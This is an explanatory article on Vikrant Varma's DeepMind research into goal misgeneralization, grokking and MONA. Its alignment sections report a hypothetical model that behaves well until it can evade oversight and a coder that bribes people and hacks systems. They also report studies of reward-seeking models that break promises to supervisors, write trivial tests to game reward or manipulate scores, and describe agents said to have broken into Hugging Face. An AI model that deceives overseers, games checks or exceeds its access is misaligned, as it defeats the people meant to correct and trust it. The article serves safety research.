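# Vikrant Varma's research on goal misgeneralization, grokking and latent knowledge

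## Who is Vikrant Varma, and what connects the research?

Vikrant Varma is a research engineer at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. Varma is known mainly for three papers written with colleagues there. The first, from 2022, is about systems that learn the wrong goal even though the feedback they received was correct. A 2023 paper explains grokking, in which a neural network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get unseen ones right. Another 2023 paper examines a proposed method for finding the knowledge stored in a language model (a network that predicts text) without giving the method any right answers.

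### Career and authorship

Most of what is public about Varma's career comes from a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan for AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. Varma had mostly worked in software engineering before joining DeepMind around 2019, and was on the alignment team about a year later, with no research experience. The earliest paper on Varma's page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, is a 2020 paper with 24 authors on agents that learn by imitating people. Another paper listed there, from January 2022, is about using human feedback to train agents safely in simulated 3D environments, and lists Varma second of six authors.

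By April 2024 Varma was technical lead of DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders, tools that break down a network's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. dblp lists three papers on them from that year. In 2025 Varma was second author of the paper on MONA, a training method meant to keep AI systems from gaming their rewards through multi-step plans. ML Anthology's *Varma, Vikrant* lists the paper under ICML, a major machine learning conference. Varma's profile on the forum LessWrong gives the position as "Research Engineer at DeepMind". The profile is undated, but it lists an update on MONA posted three months after the paper, so it dates from spring 2025 or later.

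Varma told Filan that the alignment team was split roughly evenly between testing for dangerous capabilities, mechanistic interpretability (taking a trained network apart to see how it computes its answers), helping the people who rate AI outputs, and newer projects. The team later became part of a larger AGI Safety & Alignment Team, according to the recruitment notice *AGI safety and alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, does not list Varma among its mentors for winter 2024–25, nor do Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues in their review of the winter 2023–24 cohort.

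Varma shares first authorship of all three papers and is sole first author of none.

| Paper | Equal first authors | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) | Rohin Shah, Vikrant Varma | Ramana Kumar, Mary Phuong, Victoria Krakovna, Jonathan Uesato, Zachary Kenton |
| *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) | Vikrant Varma, Rohin Shah | Zachary Kenton, János Kramár, Ramana Kumar |
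| *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) | Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma, Zachary Kenton | Johannes Gasteiger, Vladimir Mikulik, Rohin Shah |

The companion post *Discussion* says that the order of the knowledge paper's three first authors is random. Shah and Kenton worked on all three papers with Varma, so the ideas in them belong to a group. When Filan asked about his own part, Varma described a mixture of proposing research ideas, learning from people who had been in alignment longer, and supplying engineering skill.

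### Choice of projects and views on safety research

Filan also asked whether the three papers had something in common that explained why Varma worked on them. Varma said all three were "accessible as an engineer without much research experience", which was one of the main criteria for choosing them. For the first two or three years on the team, Varma was mostly learning how other people thought about alignment, and looked for projects that good, fast engineering would speed up the most.

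Varma moved to sparse autoencoders for similar reasons. He was drawn partly by a remark from Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. As Varma remembered it, Olah said that interpretability might become mostly an engineering problem if these tools worked. Filan replied that a lot of science remained to be done on them. Varma agreed, but still thought they offered a more direct path to the largest models than earlier techniques, which needed much more human labour for each network.

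By 2024 Varma had come to prefer high-risk projects with a large possible payoff, the kind that might matter if "alignment by default" fails. Alignment by default is the hope that AI systems will turn out well aligned without a special research breakthrough. Some problems may need years of work in which each step depends on the one before, and clear evidence that the work is necessary could come too late to start it. Varma's example was eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of recovering information that a model has and uses but does not necessarily state. Varma thought there were useful experiments to do immediately, but also a need for methods that would still work on superintelligent systems. Varma had an earlier interest in how AI could go badly wrong, and co-wrote *Clarifying AI X-risk* (short for existential risk) with seven others. *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*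 (Vika, 2022) collects the team's posts on the subject.

Varma also made a case to Filan for the science of deep learning, which studies what a given training process tends to produce in general, whereas mechanistic interpretability usually studies one particular network. Varma considered this work important, tractable and neglected, and credited many of these opinions to conversations with Shah. In Varma's view, companies have little incentive to fund it because a researcher may spend a long time on a puzzle without improving any large model. Filan asked why people who care about safety would be more patient than people who care about profit. Varma replied that safety benefits from several uncorrelated bets, but conceded that the same is probably true of AI capabilities and admitted to guessing about why companies fund so little of this work. The better-supported part of the answer was that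 Varma knew of far fewer researchers who could do this kind of science well than researchers who could lower a model's training error.

This kind of research can also help developers build more powerful AI. Varma responded to that worry with a forecast, "one story that I find plausible", and expressed a good deal of uncertainty about it. In this story, developers advance towards human-level AI about as fast as they can, with monitoring, red lines and responsible scaling policies in place. Responsible scaling policies are company commitments that tie further development to safety measures. If these safeguards reveal real danger, as Varma expected, developers coordinate a slowdown or even a pause at around human level. They then use the systems they have to make rapid progress on alignment, while preventing anyone outside the agreement from racing ahead. Varma hoped for the cooperation that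 each step needs but did not claim to be able to predict it. It was also unclear how long the alignment work would take.

The forecast bears on whether to publish, because if developers will reach human-level systems anyway, a paper on interpretability or the science of deep learning does little to speed up progress. Varma did expect developers to adopt interpretability techniques for their own purposes within a few years, yet was "pretty sympathetic" to the argument that safety-minded researchers should do this work in secret. These two positions are hard to combine in practice, and Varma's own record favors openness. dblp lists Varma and nine colleagues as the authors of *Gemma Scope*, an August 2024 release of open sparse autoencoders for one of Google's language models.

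### Underspecification and inductive bias

The three papers can also be read as sharing a technical idea, although Varma did not offer it as the common thread. In each, several solutions satisfy the training requirements about equally well, and something else determines which one training produces. Varma came close to this idea when he told Filan that grokking seemed worth studying because an explanation might reveal something about "what kinds of programs we expect deep learning to find".

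A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a picture or a passage of text, into an output. The output depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the outputs match a set of examples, the training data. Researchers hold back other examples, the test data, to check how the network performs on inputs it wasn't trained on. The network also computes many intermediate numbers between input and output, called activations. Parameters stay fixed after training, but activations change with each input, so researchers examine activations to learn what information a network has computed about a particular sentence.

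Suppose the training data consist of two points, (0, 0) and (2, 4), and the task is to predict the second number from the first. The rules 2x and x² both fit the points exactly, but at x = 3 they give 6 and 9, and nothing in the data favours either answer. More generally, any rule of the form ax + bx² fits both points as long as a + 2b = 2. Its prediction at x = 3 is then 6 + 3b, which can be any number.

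This is underspecification, where several learned functions fit the training data equally well but disagree on new inputs. More data reduces it. A third example at (3, 6) would force b to be 0 and leave 2x as the only rule of that form. But a more flexible learner could still learn 2x + x(x − 2)(x − 3), which fits all three points and gives 16 at x = 4, where 2x gives 8. Large neural networks are much more flexible than that learner.

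Training nevertheless ends with one function. Inductive bias is whatever in the model, the data and the training method makes one of the equally fitting functions a more likely result than the others. With two points and the form ax + bx², we can calculate the bias exactly. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Only the point (2, 4) produces any error, and since the output at that point is 2a + 4b, each step changes b by twice as much as a. If both parameters start at 0, training ends at 0.4x + 0.8x², which predicts 8.4 at x = 3. If a starts at 1 and b at 0, it ends at 1.2x + 0.4x², which predicts 7.2. If a starts at 2 and b at 0, training changes nothing because 2x already fits, so the prediction is 6.

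Real networks depend on their starting points too. Varma told Filan that practitioners often train the same network from a hundred random starts and keep the handful that perform best, because the runs vary in how well they do on test data.

Developers can change the bias by adding a penalty on large parameters, such as a² + b². This penalty is 4 for the rule 2x, 1 for x², and 0.8 for 0.4x + 0.8x², the lowest of any rule of this form that fits. With a small weight on the penalty, all three runs eventually get very close to that last rule, though this takes much longer than the initial fit. Most people would probably call 2x the simplest of these three rules, but it has the largest penalty. A training method can therefore favour functions that are "simple" in some precise sense without favouring the one a person had in mind.

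If later inputs are always 0 or 2, every rule above is perfect, and testing on more such inputs will not tell the rules apart. The choice of rule begins to matter at x = 3. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system is trained on and those it meets afterwards. Test data from the same source as the training data may not reveal what will happen under such a shift.

The papers fit this pattern to different degrees. In the grokking paper, a network can either memorise the examples or compute the rule behind them. Both solutions do well on the training data, and the authors attribute the late switch from memorising to computing the rule to a penalty on large parameters. There is no distribution shift, because the test examples come from the same small task. The knowledge paper is about a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a language model's activations.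 The method that the authors criticise requires only that the probe give consistent verdicts on a statement and its negation, and many properties other than truth meet that requirement. Varma told Filan that everything then depends on what is simple to extract from the model, which is a statement about inductive bias.

The 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization is the closest match. In it, the rival functions are whole ways of behaving that can each score perfectly in training, even with correct feedback, and differ only when the environment changes. The system may then keep acting competently but pursue a goal its developers never intended.

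## How can a system learn the wrong goal from correct feedback?

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in a 3D landscape in a random order, which it does not know at the start. It gains reward for each correct sphere, loses reward for each wrong one, and can observe the reward it has received so far. In training, a bot that visited the spheres in the correct order often accompanied the agent, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced this bot with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, and the agent followed that too. It navigated around obstacles as well as before, but its reward kept falling further below zero and ended far below what random movement would have earned.

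The training feedback was correct, since the agent earned reward only for visiting the spheres in the right order, not for following the bot. But the bot always used the right order during training, so following it also meant visiting the spheres in that order. Even when the bot dropped out partway through, the agent could repeat the order it had just seen.

The same agent failed differently when the researchers flipped its view upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This loss of capability is fairly harmless, since an agent that does nothing usually earns 0 or 1. The agent did much worse when it followed the anti-expert, because it was still competent.

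### The definition

Both failures begin with underspecification. To tell them apart, Shah and colleagues had to define "capability" and "goal".

A model is capable of a task in some setting if tuning, such as a better prompt or a little extra training, gets it to do the task well there. The tuning must be quick compared with learning the task from scratch. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model does the corresponding task well without any tuning. The model need not represent the goal internally or want anything, and its behaviour can be consistent with several goals at once.

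Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

In an example from the paper's appendix, an assistant learns to book flights for Alice by searching for weights on cost, number of stops and flying at night that explain her past choices. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the assistant happens to settle on 1, −5 and 2. Alice once chose the top flight in this table, which both sets of weights score highest.

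| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Night, nonstop, cost 7 | −10 | 9 |
| Night, one stop, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| Day, one stop, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |

Alice's other past booking also fits both sets of weights, because she again took the only nonstop flight. But when there are several nonstop flights, the learned weights favour high prices and night departures, which Alice dislikes. Changing three numbers would correct this, so the assistant is capable of booking as Alice would, and the case meets the definition of goal misgeneralization. The assistant could not learn as quickly to pick the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no weight for the number of daytime flights.

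### CoinRun, mesa-optimization and specification gaming

The best-known example of the failure comes from Langosco and colleagues, who trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran to the end and mostly ignored the coin. Shah and colleagues replicated this and found that the agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so it had apparently been hitting the coin by accident on its way to the end.

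Langosco and colleagues defined goal misgeneralization for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They said it occurs when an agent acts in a goal-directed way but earns little reward. The DeepMind definition covers any learning system and also requires that the model be capable of the intended goal.

Goal misgeneralization is also broader than mesa-optimization, a term from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. A mesa-optimizer is a learned model that searches for ways to achieve an explicitly represented objective. The sphere-visiting agent may not do this, but it is still an example of goal misgeneralization because the definition depends only on behaviour.

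In specification gaming, by contrast, the feedback is wrong. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that collected points by going round in circles instead of finishing the race. The game awarded those points, so more training with the same scoring would only have reinforced the behaviour. Researchers often call this a problem of outer alignment, a mismatch between what the designers want and what they reward. Goal misgeneralization is a problem of inner alignment, because the system ends up pursuing something other than what they reward.

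### The other experiments

Monster Gridworld is a small 2D game in which an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. The agent can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters are around and apples once they are gone. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. The agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone, although shields had never earned it a point. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had seen the monsters disappear, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

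In Tree Gridworld, the agent causes the distribution shift itself. It earns reward by chopping trees, and trees grow back more slowly when few are left. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always earned it more reward. Once it chopped well, it cleared all the trees in most copies of the environment, then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop less. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could never recover.

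The failure does not require reinforcement learning. The team gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Every example had two unknowns, and the model was supposed to ask for their values before answering. It handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" Its instructions were to give the answer once it knew all the values, but its behaviour fitted the different goal of asking at least one question first.

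InstructGPT is a doubtful example of goal misgeneralization. OpenAI had tuned this language model on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If the training questions were mostly innocent, "give an informative answer" would have fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal. But OpenAI had told the people rating the answers to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer. If they did, the feedback was flawed and the failure was not goal misgeneralization. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy, and Shah and colleagues left the matter open. Classifying a real product's failure can therefore depend on details of the training data that outsiders rarely see.

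### From small games to catastrophic risk

In its argument about catastrophe, the paper compares two highly capable models that behave identically in training. One does its task as the designers intended. The other pursues an undesired goal, but has worked out that its developers may shut it down if it behaves badly, so it behaves well until it can get around their oversight. Even a perfect scoring function gives both models the same score, so the feedback doesn't determine which one training produces.

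Shah and colleagues also tell a more detailed story about a system trained to write code that human programmers approve. It learns the goal of getting people to click the "merge" button. For a long time the best way to do that is to write good code. When the system becomes capable enough, it hacks into financial systems and bribes people to click. They called the story "quite implausible" as written, but knew of no concrete technical reason that ruled out such a catastrophe.

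*Clarifying AI X-risk*, a post Varma co-wrote the same year, sorts accounts of AI catastrophe by what causes the misalignment and how it leads to disaster. In the team's own threat model, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization together produce a system that seeks power.

The experiments support only part of this argument. They show that goal misgeneralization can happen, but the team built most of them to display it, so they are weak evidence of how often it happens. The team acknowledges this and calls for systematic work, such as varying features that never changed in training and measuring how often the wrong goal appears. It also acknowledges that its account does not predict which goal a system will learn, since that depends on inductive bias. This is a large gap in the case of the deceptive model, because the danger depends on how likely training is to produce that model rather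 than its honest counterpart, and an agent that hoards shields is weak evidence about that.

The definition is also loose about what counts as a goal, since almost any behaviour is consistent with some goal. One could say that the agent with the flipped view had the goal of staying near the top of the map. Shah and colleagues guard against this by requiring the task to be "non-trivial", but deciding what is trivial takes judgement. The definition works best when the alternative goal is obvious, such as following a bot.

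### Remedies that rely on correct feedback

The simplest remedy is more varied training data. It worked in Monster Gridworld, and in CoinRun an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was placed. But developers have to know what to vary. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI scheduler trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when no one would have thought to include a pandemic in its training. It learns to book restaurants rather than to arrange meetings where its user prefers.

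An algorithm can do some of the searching. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider a mouse in a maze where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is somewhere else in 1% of the training mazes. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Ordinary training maximises the average score, but never perfectly, so it could easily end with this behaviour. If the cheese is always somewhere else after training, the same mouse may fail in every maze.

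Minimax-regret training trains an agent to minimize its worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score in the same maze. An adversary picks the mazes where the agent's regret is largest. Against the corner-seeking mouse, it would choose only mazes with the cheese away from the corner, and the mouse's loss would rise from 0.01 to a very large value. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent within 0.01 of the best achievable worst-case regret also comes within 0.01 of the best possible score on any mix of mazes available to the adversary. In their gridworld experiments, current regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal.

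The proof assumes that the agent can train in the rare, revealing mazes and that the reward there is correct. If developers cannot create such situations before deployment, one option is for the system to maintain uncertainty by keeping several functions that fit the training data and asking a person whenever those functions disagree. Shah and colleagues point out that a system that acts only when all the functions agree may ask far too often, while one that averages over them depends heavily on the prior probability it assigns to each.

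### When the wrong goal is to please the grader

More varied data help only if the wrong goal sometimes earns a lower score than the right one. That may never happen when a model's goal is to do whatever its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this goal reward-seeking and present a way to measure it. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of an RL run without safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

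Both copies then faced coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So the late version's behaviour depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. In coding tasks about harmless matters of style, the late version also chose the style that the grader rewarded more often than the earlier version did.

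Reward-seeking can arise from either correct or flawed feedback. If the grader always rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to please the grader has learned the wrong goal from correct feedback, and its behaviour differs from what they want only when the grader is absent or mistaken. If the grader also rewards cheating, the feedback is flawed. The o3 result does not distinguish between these cases. In another experiment by Højmark and colleagues, the feedback was clearly flawed because it rewarded cheating on tests. This training increased the open model gpt-oss-120b's shift in behaviour towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

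Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from specification gaming, which Meinke calls reward-hacking. A model that considers rigging a test, decides that a grader would probably catch it, and does the work properly is seeking reward without gaming anything. The boat in the racing game did the opposite, exploiting the scoring without any concept of a grader. Meinke, who co-wrote the o3 study, thinks reward-seeking also explains why OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Training had surely never rewarded that act, so Meinke attributes it to a general pursuit of high scores.

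Varied training could even make this goal more likely. The forum post *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which an AI can solve each task either with a skill specific to that task or by reasoning about what will earn reward. Practice at reasoning about reward carries over between tasks, so as the number of different tasks grows, this habit can become dominant even if it was rare at the start. This requires the habit to give an advantage on average and to carry over at least as well as the specific skills do. The author warns against taking the details seriously, and one commenter objected that the model includes no penalty for learning skills, which could change the result in either direction.

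Other researchers are studying how habits like this spread. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more common during RL. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a toy system to show that a trait can spread without being rewarded itself. Reward depended only on the quality of an action, yet a trait became more common if it correlated positively with quality and rarer if it correlated negatively.

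Training on varied data discourages narrow substitute goals such as "go to the corner", but if the toy model in *Physics of RL* is right, it may favour a substitute that works everywhere. It is uncertain how far this applies to real models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, but did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on the model or how its developers trained it, and is not an automatic result of RL.

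If two models behave identically, developers have to look inside them to tell them apart. Interpretability could let developers prefer models that give good answers for good reasons, although Shah and colleagues warn that a deceptive model might learn to fool interpretability tools. Some encouraging evidence comes from work by Anthropic, cited by Højmark and colleagues, in which a monitor that read the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader and suppressed it, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the model was using the representation.

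Recursive evaluation, in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems, seems less suited to this problem. In debate, for instance, two models earn reward by exposing flaws in each other's actions. This can correct flawed feedback, but a deceptive model does nothing wrong in training, so even a better judge would find no flaws in its actions. Shah and colleagues hope that a helper sharing the model's parameters or activations could also reveal the model's knowledge, but this version has much the same difficulties as interpretability.

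### MONA and flawed feedback

Flawed feedback is a separate problem. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes language models that learned to overstate the correctness of their answers or to manipulate a score they could access, sometimes while their ordinary performance held steady or improved. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) address a version of this problem in which an AI games its reward through a multi-step plan that no human overseer can recognize as gaming.

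Ordinary RL trains an agent to maximise its current reward plus all the rewards it can expect later. Training can therefore reinforce an early action because it makes later rewards easier to get, even dishonestly. MONA trains each action only on the reward for that step, so later rewards cannot reinforce it. To keep the agent from becoming short-sighted, an overseer judges how useful the action is likely to be in the long run and adds that judgement to the reward for the step. The overseer must not base this judgement on how the action turned out, because later rewards would then influence training indirectly and the agent could again learn to game them.

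In one experiment, an agent based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests earned reward for being correct, but not for being thorough. For example, a thorough set and a trivial set might both earn 1, while the agent's code then earns 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1 on the trivial ones. Ordinary RL adds the two rewards, giving 1.6 for thorough tests and 2 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA counts only the reward for the tests themselves, which is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't favour trivial tests. These numbers are illustrative, but the results followed the same pattern in ten runs of each method. The agent trained with ordinary RL learned to write tests that were trivial to pass, and it earned high reward in training but did poorly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent earned less reward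 in training but solved the problems much better.

MONA protects only against plans that need several steps. A single flattering answer can still earn undeserved reward, and the agent still has an incentive to persuade the overseer that an action is a good idea. MONA also limits performance, because its agents will not learn strategies that people cannot understand, whether harmful or brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to top Go players but turned out to be excellent. An overseer would not have approved it in advance. The researchers considered the dangers of the AI systems of early 2025 limited, so they did not recommend training those systems with MONA and proposed it as preparation for much more capable ones.

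## Why does a network start to generalise long after memorising its data?

Goal misgeneralization becomes visible when a trained network is used in new situations. In grokking, the network changes while training on the same task, long after it has memorised its training examples.

Researchers at OpenAI discovered the effect in 2021. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on half of the division table modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses only the numbers 0 to 96 and wraps round like the hours on a clock. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn about numbers only from the equations. Its accuracy on the training equations was almost perfect within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other equations barely improved for the first 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach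 the same level. Networks took longer to generalise when they had less training data. In a task about combining permutations, when the network trained on 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the data added 40–50% to the typical time to generalise.

Filan asked Varma why alignment researchers should care about grokking when it had appeared only in toy settings. Grokking looks a little like a feared scenario in which a network behaves normally, suddenly understands something and then generalises very differently. Varma called this similarity superficial and was more interested in what the puzzle might reveal about training in general. The project proposed a theory, derived new predictions from it and tested them, which is the method Varma recommends for the science of deep learning.

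### Two competing circuits

For every input, a network computes a number called a logit for each possible answer, and outputs the answer with the highest logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With 113 possible answers, the correct answer gets a probability of 57% if its logit is 5 higher than all the others, and 99.5% if it is 10 higher. So even a network that gets every training example right can reduce its training loss, the measure of error that training minimises, by making its logits larger. This usually requires larger parameters.

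Weight decay pushes the other way by penalising large parameters. For two parameters a and b, the penalty is proportional to a² + b², which is the square of the parameter norm. Training settles where the two pressures balance.

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose that two kinds of circuit (internal mechanisms that turn inputs into logits) compete in the network. One kind memorises the training examples and the other computes the rule behind them, and both give the right answers in training. The network learns the generalising circuit more slowly, but that circuit is more efficient, meaning it produces equally large logits with a smaller parameter norm.

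The memorising circuit develops first, and test accuracy stays low. Once the generalising circuit has formed, the network can reduce its total loss by strengthening that circuit and weakening the memorising one, because the generalising circuit produces the same logits with a smaller parameter norm. Performance on the training data hardly changes, but the network starts to answer unseen examples correctly.

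To check that these ingredients are enough, the team simulated two fixed lookup tables and let gradient descent adjust the weight on each. Test loss fell late, as in grokking. It never fell when they made the generalising table less efficient, and it fell from the start when both tables learned equally fast.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reverse-engineers the generalising circuit in a one-layer transformer that had learned to add modulo 113. The network represents numbers as angles on a circle and adds the angles, so 60 + 70 wraps around to 17. The logit for a candidate answer c is a sum of terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is a frequency, and each term equals 1 when c is correct. One term alone would barely separate neighbouring answers, since at the lowest frequency an answer that is off by one still scores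 0.998. The network combines five frequencies, and a wrong answer that scores well on one usually scores much worse on others.

This circuit grew steadily from about epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400, where an epoch is one pass through the training data, but test loss didn't fall until weight decay began to remove the memorised answers. Varma told Filan that a memorising circuit can give confident wrong answers to unseen sums, so the generalising circuit improves test accuracy only once its logits exceed those of the memorising circuit.

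### The critical dataset size

Nanda and colleagues had speculated that memorising gets more complex as the training set grows while generalising does not, so at some point memorising must become the more complex of the two. Varma and colleagues made this idea precise in terms of efficiency.

If we add an example to the training set, the generalising circuit can stay as it is because it already gives the right answer. The memorising circuit will probably get the new example wrong and need extra norm to store it, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows. With only a handful of examples, memorising should take less norm than computing the rule. As the dataset grows from there, it should reach a critical size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. The network should grok well above that size and keep memorising well below it. The critical size depends only on how the two efficiencies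 compare, so it should be the same under strong and weak weight decay, even if grokking takes longer when weight decay is weak.

The network's behaviour near the critical size depends on how quickly logits grow with the parameters. In a simple network with k layers, doubling every parameter multiplies the outputs by 2^k. Multiplying a circuit's logits by w therefore requires multiplying its parameters by only w^(1/k). If the circuit has norm P at weight 1, its weight-decay penalty at weight w is (w^(1/k) P)². The table shows this penalty for a total logit of 10 when both circuits have P = 1.

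| k | One circuit supplies all 10 | Each circuit supplies 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 4.5 |

When k = 1, splitting the work between the two circuits incurs a smaller penalty than using only one, so both persist. But when k = 4, using one circuit incurs the smaller penalty, and that circuit takes over completely. The threshold is k = 2 because the penalty grows with the square of the norm.

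With more data, the memorising circuit might have P = 2 while the generalising circuit still has P = 1. For k = 4, the generalising circuit then supplies everything. For k = 1, the penalty is lowest when the generalising circuit supplies 8 and the memorising circuit supplies 2, which gives 80 instead of 100. Varma drew a prediction from this that is not in the paper. He told Filan that if k is small enough, a little memorisation should survive even in large datasets and leave a small gap between training and test performance. He said that such a gap does exist, and that its size might be predictable from measurements of efficiency.

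### Tests on modular addition

The team trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible sums. They isolated memorisation by giving the training examples random answers, which left no rule to learn. To isolate generalisation, they trained on large datasets and checked that over 95% of the size of the logits came from the trigonometric method. As predicted, memorising needed more norm on larger datasets to produce logits of the same size, while generalising needed about the same norm at every dataset size. Efficiency also varied a lot between random starts, perhaps because some choices of frequencies are more efficient than others.

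The theory's most surprising prediction is ungrokking. If a network that has already grokked continues training on a subset of the data below the critical size, memorising becomes more efficient than generalising, so the network should stop generalising. Experiments confirmed this. As the team made the subset smaller, final test accuracy dropped sharply from near perfect to near zero, at almost the same subset size for every strength of weight decay. They also found ungrokking in other arithmetic and permutation tasks, and in most of these the threshold was again independent of weight decay.

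Ungrokking differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns from new data. In ungrokking, the network trains on fewer of the old examples and no new ones, and it loses its ability to generalise at a threshold dataset size rather than gradually as the dataset shrinks.

Ungrokking also counts against two rival explanations. One is that a network groks when it finds a good internal representation of the numbers. The other is that it moves at random among solutions that fit the training data until it reaches one that generalises. Neither explains why a network that had already grokked would return to memorising, unless something like efficiency also changed with the dataset.

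The evidence for semi-grokking, a delayed rise to middling test accuracy, is thinner. The theory allows it near the critical dataset size but does not require it, because one circuit might take over. The team ran 200 networks on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 examples, and at least six clearly semi-grokked, including one that ended at 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalised fully. The team guessed that many of the semi-grokking runs would do the same with more training, so those runs may have been slow cases of grokking rather than stable mixtures of circuits.

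The critical size also does not account for a network's starting point. One semi-grokking run reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 examples, but networks that started from a fully general solution still had that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. If efficiency alone decided the result, the starting point would not matter. Varma and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the critical size is "oversimplified", because the starting parameters and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

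### Gaps in the theory

The theory predicts that there is a threshold but not where it lies, as Varma confirmed to Filan. It also treats circuits as separate mechanisms that interact only when their logits are added, which Varma called "completely unrealistic". Much of the norm is in the same parameters when a network is memorising as when it later generalises, far more than would be expected by chance. He defended the simplified model by saying that it still makes good predictions.

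The theory describes where training ends up. It assumes that the generalising circuit develops slowly but does not fully explain why. Varma and colleagues borrow an idea from Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris, who suggest that a network can memorise examples one at a time, whereas the parts of a generalising circuit are useful only together. If the circuit's strength is the product of two parameters, and both are 0.01, raising one by 0.1 adds only 0.001 to the product. If both are 1, the same change adds 0.1. Growth is therefore slow at first and then speeds up. This does not explain why a randomly initialised network has even a weak version of the circuit to build on.

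The theory's biggest limitation is that it relies on weight decay, while the million-step run by Power and colleagues used none. Varma and colleagues reply that gradient descent may favour efficient circuits by itself, with weight decay adding to the effect. That would explain why grokking gets slower with less weight decay but can still happen without it. They did not test this idea, but Filan suggested finding a network that groks without weight decay, retraining it on smaller and smaller subsets of the data, and checking whether it ungroks below some size. Varma agreed that the theory predicts it would.

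### Later accounts of grokking

A month after the paper, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) directly challenged its circuit theory in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. They trained a two-layer network on modular addition without weight decay, and it grokked while its parameter norm increased. Under the circuit theory, the norm should fall as the more efficient circuit takes over.

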